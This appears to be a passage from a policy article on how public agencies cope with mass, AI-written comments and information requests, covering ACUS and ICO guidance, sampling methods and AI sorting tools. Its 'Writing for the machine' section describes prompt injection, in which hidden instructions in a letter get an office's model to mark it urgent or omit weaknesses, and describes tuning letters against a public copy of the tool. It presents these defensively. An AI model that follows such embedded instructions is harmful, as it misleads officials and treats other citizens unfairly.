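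The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, addressed this problem in its recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It recommends that agencies have software that picks out the unique content of each comment, which would show staff the sentence about the wiring. An agency could publish one example of a mass letter if it explains what it left out and includes the copies in any total it reports. ACUS would also let a campaign send one comment with many signatures, so that nobody has to merge copies.

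Comparing wording is much less effective for grouping AI-written letters, which can make the same argument with almost no five-word phrases in common. Software has to group them by meaning instead, which makes it more likely to merge two arguments that differ in an important detail. Two residents who have never met may also send similar letters because they used the same chatbot, so similar wording is weaker evidence of a campaign than it used to be.

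### What a thousand copies are worth

The purpose of a consultation determines whether merging comments loses anything important. American agencies don't have to side with the majority of commenters. But a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored relevant information, as Reeve Bull, then research director at ACUS, explains in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* (2020). If an engineer shows that an agency left the cost of rewiring out of its estimate, the agency has to correct the estimate once, whether it receives her letter once or a thousand times.

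A sensible rule is to merge repeated arguments but keep separate facts apart. If a thousand households each report their own wiring bill, they supply a thousand facts, and merging them into "concerns about cost" would hide that some paid $200 and others $5,000.

Some evidence suggests that agencies use the content of comments. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies later modified and found that about 11% had their wording taken directly into the rule. For provisions that agencies added, the figure was 26%. These figures cover only provisions that changed, so they do not show how likely a comment is to change a rule. A language model made the judgements, and people who checked 70 of the direct-uptake cases confirmed 80% of them. An agency may also have got the wording from a meeting with the lobbyist who submitted the comment.

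When agencies weigh comments by content rather than number, faking a crowd of commenters becomes less useful, but forgers have more reason to invent facts. A forged bill for wiring work could do more damage than a thousand fake opinions if officials rely on it, so they need to check any fact that would change their decision. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies disclose in the final rule when they rely on a comment they know to be computer-generated or falsely attributed.

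Some people think this approach gives too little weight to the number of comments. A writer at the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, campaigners objected that an ACUS draft might treat genuine mass comments as a nuisance. ACUS took no position on whether the number of comments should count. According to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice-and-comment process* (2021), Congress never made it entirely clear whether agencies should treat comments as a measure of opinion or only as a source of information.

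The critics have a point, because many decisions depend on values as well as facts. No engineer can work out whether a quieter neighbourhood is worth losing a go-kart track. But counting letters is a poor way for a council to learn what residents prefer, even when every letter is real, because people who write in differ from other residents.

The 2021 recommendation, which predates ChatGPT, is also becoming outdated. It advises agencies to flag, where feasible, comments whose content comes from software rather than a human. In 2021 that mostly meant bots, but it would now cover a resident who asked a chatbot to write up her complaint. ACUS has begun a new study and is taking comments until 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that the study covers AI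 tools and will go to the full conference in December 2027 or June 2028. Until then, agencies have to work with the 2021 advice.

### Asking people who did not write in

A random-sample survey measures opinion without relying on volunteers. The office picks people by chance from a list such as the electoral roll and asks them all the same questions. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A lobbyist who sends 10,000 letters doesn't affect who gets picked. Even if the lobbyist added 2,000 false names to a list of 200,000, they would make up only about 1% of the sample.

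Surveys can still mislead, because not everyone answers. If 20% of residents strongly oppose a plan and 60% of them reply, while only 20% of the other residents do, opponents make up 43% of the replies. A campaign can make this worse by urging its supporters to answer, but it can't add people who weren't selected for the survey. Reminders and home visits help more than adjusting the results for age or sex, which does little to correct for strength of feeling. An online survey that anyone can join lacks the protection of a selected sample, so agents can fill it in too.

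Many people have no opinion on a technical rule until somebody asks. A citizens' assembly gives them time to form one. The organisers invite people at random and choose perhaps 100 who together resemble the population in age, sex and neighbourhood, so a campaign can't add members by sending more letters. The members hear experts and campaigners from several sides, discuss the question over a few weekends, and vote on recommendations.

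An assembly of 100 members would have a margin of error of about ten points, so it is better for learning what people conclude after thinking about a question than for measuring opinion. It takes months, and the organisers can influence the result through their choice of question and speakers. Its members are also few enough for a hostile government to compile a file on each, as the UAE-directed operation did with members of the European Parliament. Organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the names private until the vote.

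Neither method replaces an open consultation. A random sample of 1,000 residents would probably not include the one engineer who noticed the mistake about the wiring.

### Letting software read first

Agencies sorted comments mechanically long before they had language models. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls contractors photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the pieces by category. At least seven American federal agencies now use AI to help with this work. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had introduced AI tools in response to possible flooding in 21 of their 84 cases, nearly always for one step of the process.

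The British government's tool, Consult, reads all the responses to a consultation question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. It then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials can correct these assignments. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), one of the more detailed tests of such a tool, used a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six experts divided the responses between them and took a median of 23 seconds to check each one. They left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

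The tool's average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. This score falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If it finds two of three correct themes and adds none, for example, it scores 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so the tool seems to sort almost as consistently as people. But the Scottish experts saw the tool's answers before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. The government team that built the tool also ran the test.

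Consult did much worse when a response fitted none of its themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the experts used it 793 times. Some of the experts' labels were mistakes, but others marked new points that the tool had not recognised. The experts later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first list, before it shortened it. Unusual points were the easiest to lose, as they are with forms and merging.

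Makinson and colleagues argue that these errors had little effect because policymakers care mostly about the ranking of themes. But in the question they use as an illustration, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 responses and another second with 277. The experts reversed that order, counting 250 responses for the first theme and 329 for the second, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the experts.

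In a later consultation, Consult sorted tens of thousands of responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At 23 seconds each, 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 responses, so they can't have checked them all at that speed. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Part of that gap exists because the tool had two chances to match. *Consult*, from the government's technology department (DSIT), treats the output as a first stage that analysts then have to take further.

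The choice of model also affects what officials see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what food shops must stock to accept American food aid. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported the rule 91 to 96% of the time, but correctly chose its main argument from a list written by experts only 41 to 70% of the time. The model that was best at telling support from opposition when it had no list was the worst at choosing arguments from the list. An agency that tests only whether a tool can tell support from opposition may therefore buy one that misreports people's reasons.

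These figures are tentative because they rely on one reading of 150 comments, many comments fit several themes, and newer models may do better. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and using their disagreements to decide what people should read. Even with the experts' list, all four models agreed on only 30% of the comments, so people would have to read 70% if every disagreement went to them. Sending only comments that got three or more different themes, or on which the models disagreed about support, would reduce that to about 21%.

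Asking a model what the public would say is a poor substitute for a consultation. Spangher and colleagues found that only 18 to 30% of models' feedback on proposed rules matched real comments. The models' suggestions were more general than the real comments and cited less evidence. Most models' feedback also agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions.

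Mistakes matter more when the office is deciding individual cases. One misfiled comment among thousands will rarely change a rule, but a tenant whose eviction appeal is misfiled may lose her home. Letting software move cases up the queue is safer than letting it reject them, though the cases it fails to move up will wait longer. CMS warns that using software to draft replies can introduce errors and breach confidentiality, and that an impersonal reply can make a dispute worse.

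### Writing for the machine

When an office uses software to read letters, senders can try to manipulate the software. In a prompt injection, a sender hides instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the office. The model might then mark the letter as urgent or leave a weakness out of its summary. This is possible because the office's instructions and the sender's letter both reach the model as text. A less obvious method is to run a copy of the tool and rewrite a letter until the tool puts it in the category the sender wants. Consult's code is public, which lets outsiders check it for bias but also lets senders test their letters on it.

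No known filter catches every such trick, so an office should limit what a successful trick can do. The model that reads incoming letters should not be able to approve a payment, delete a file or send an email. Staff should also read the original letter before relying on a summary for anything that would change the decision.

Officials can misuse these tools too. Government Executive reports that staff of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore comments that mention race. A court is more likely to discover such an instruction if the agency keeps its instructions to the model and a record of how each comment was sorted.

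The law limits how much an office can automate. Schmitz and colleagues note that laws often prevent governments from automating decisions. In the European Union, data protection law forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. An American agency has to show a court that it reasoned from the evidence to its decision, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the model did.

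Having a person approve the result may not be enough, because an official who approves a draft every few seconds isn't really making the decision. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a plan for Google's Gemini to do most of the drafting of American transport regulations, with staff monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

When both sides use AI, each can also create more work for the other. An adviser at the same transport department said a request to companies for information or proposals used to get perhaps 10 responses and now gets 500, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to analyse their proposals, though people will make the final decisions. If companies write proposals to suit that AI, the department may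 need more checks.

Agents can also prolong disputes by answering the office's replies. If agents answer 80% of those replies, the office receives an average of five letters per dispute. It can stop this by giving one full answer, closing the matter and explaining how to appeal.

Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that adding obstacles for agents would start an arms race that both sides lose. He wants governments to clarify their rules instead. He asked an agent whether his council tax band was fair, and it found that his band was higher than all his neighbours'. He estimates that an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12 pence. Clearer rules would let an agent tell people that they have no case before they appeal, but would also help people who do have a case, so the number of appeals might still rise.

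### An AI-drafted request is still a request

British freedom of information law shows what an office may refuse. On 6 May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, announced guidance on AI-generated requests (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). Authorities had reported that requests were growing in number and complexity. Requests to government departments and agencies had reached record highs, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026).

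The ICO's guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI like any other writing tool. An authority must respond to an AI-drafted request that meets the ordinary conditions in section 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, such as describing the information wanted. A request that cites a non-existent case can still be valid. Staff may politely correct the mistake, ask what an unclear request means, and help the requester narrow a request that would exceed the legal cost limit.

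Section 14 lets an authority refuse vexatious or repeated requests. The ICO lists five situations in which an authority may consider doing so when people use AI:

- The request is an excessive burden that the cost limit doesn't cover.
- The person keeps asking for substantially similar information.
- The person only wants to disrupt the authority's work or use up its resources.
- The person pursues matters that the authority has already said it considers closed.
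- A group sends many related requests as part of a campaign.

According to the ICO's *Are requests made as part of a campaign vexatious?*, an authority needs evidence that requests are linked before treating them as a campaign, and must first rule out that many people became interested in the subject independently. The ICO's example is a lecturer who sent the University of Salford 13 requests in November 2009, after it had dismissed him. The university was also receiving similar requests from a few people connected to him. A tribunal agreed in 2011 that they had mounted a campaign to disrupt the university.

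A campaign of information requests is not vexatious in itself, since it may reflect a serious public concern. But an authority may refuse the requests if their total burden is out of proportion to their value, even when the people behind them sincerely want the information. The ICO's examples of evidence that requests are linked include identical or very similar requests, a sudden burst of them and a website that mentions the campaign. An authority would be wise not to rely on similar wording alone, because chatbots can produce similar text for people who have no connection to each other.

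If the person complains, the authority has to prove its case. The ICO recommends keeping a log of relevant letters and behaviour, and does not accept a count of letters as enough. Someone may have written many times because the authority ignored their earlier letters. The authority can use only evidence from before its deadline to respond, normally 20 working days, even if it answers late. This makes refusals harder for an office that is already overwhelmed.

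Authorities and the ICO can also get this wrong. Tozers' *When ‘Vexatious’ Goes Too Far* describes a tribunal that overturned an ICO decision, and concludes that section 14 is not a "convenient shield" against embarrassing requests. An authority that uses AI to handle requests may create more material to search, because people can ask for the prompts its staff used.

### Preparing one records office

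Consider a hypothetical council records office that can clear 50 requests a week and receives 45, which leaves little room for a surge. The manager starts by using the risk matrix to audit the office's exposure. Requests arrive as free text of any length, and the law requires an answer. The manager also finds in the log that eight requests a week are for figures on parking fines. If the office published those figures every month and nobody had to request them, it would receive 37 requests a week.

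The council's lawyer then lists which responses are lawful. The office may advise people to keep requests short, and the ICO supplies wording for this. It may offer a form but can't insist on one, because even a request through social media is generally valid. It can't reject a request on the grounds that a detector flagged it as AI-written. Schmitz and colleagues recommend such legal reviews because uncertainty about the law can delay useful preparation.

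The manager also writes the emergency rules in advance. If the backlog passes 100 requests, or two weeks' work, two trained colleagues from another department join the team, and staff use prepared answers for common questions. Any extra restriction ends after 30 days unless a senior official renews it and publishes the reason. Having rules already in place makes it harder for the council to invent a restriction because it dislikes a critic.

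Some people can't wait for a backlog to clear. A tenant, for example, may need her housing file for a court hearing next week. Others can't write easily and may need to explain a request in person. The office keeps a telephone line and a counter for both groups. If it moved every letter marked "urgent" to the front, agents would soon mark all their letters urgent, so it asks for evidence it can check, such as the hearing notice. A clerk can make exceptions for people who have no such document.

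The manager needs to measure mistakes as well as delays. The number of requests waiting and the age of the oldest show the backlog, and the hours spent on each request show whether requests are getting more complex. The manager cannot tell from complaints alone how many people the office wrongly refused. Suppose the office refuses 200 requests a year, and a colleague from outside the team rechecks 50 of them at random and finds five wrong. That suggests about 20 wrongful refusals a year. If only one in five of those people complained, the office would have heard from about four of them.

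Some of this work can start at once. The times below are rough estimates for an office of this size.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Publish advice on using AI and start an evidence log | Days |
| Write emergency rules, prepared answers and an optional form | Weeks |
| Audit exposure and review the law | Weeks to months |
| Test an AI sorting tool on old requests | Months |
| Connect records across departments, add digital identity or pay benefits without an application | Years |

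The measures that take longest to introduce could remove the most work. If a council already knows who qualifies for a benefit and pays it automatically, nobody has to apply. But automatic payment needs shared data, money and often new legislation. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect unprepared governments to fall back on fees, caps and closed channels.
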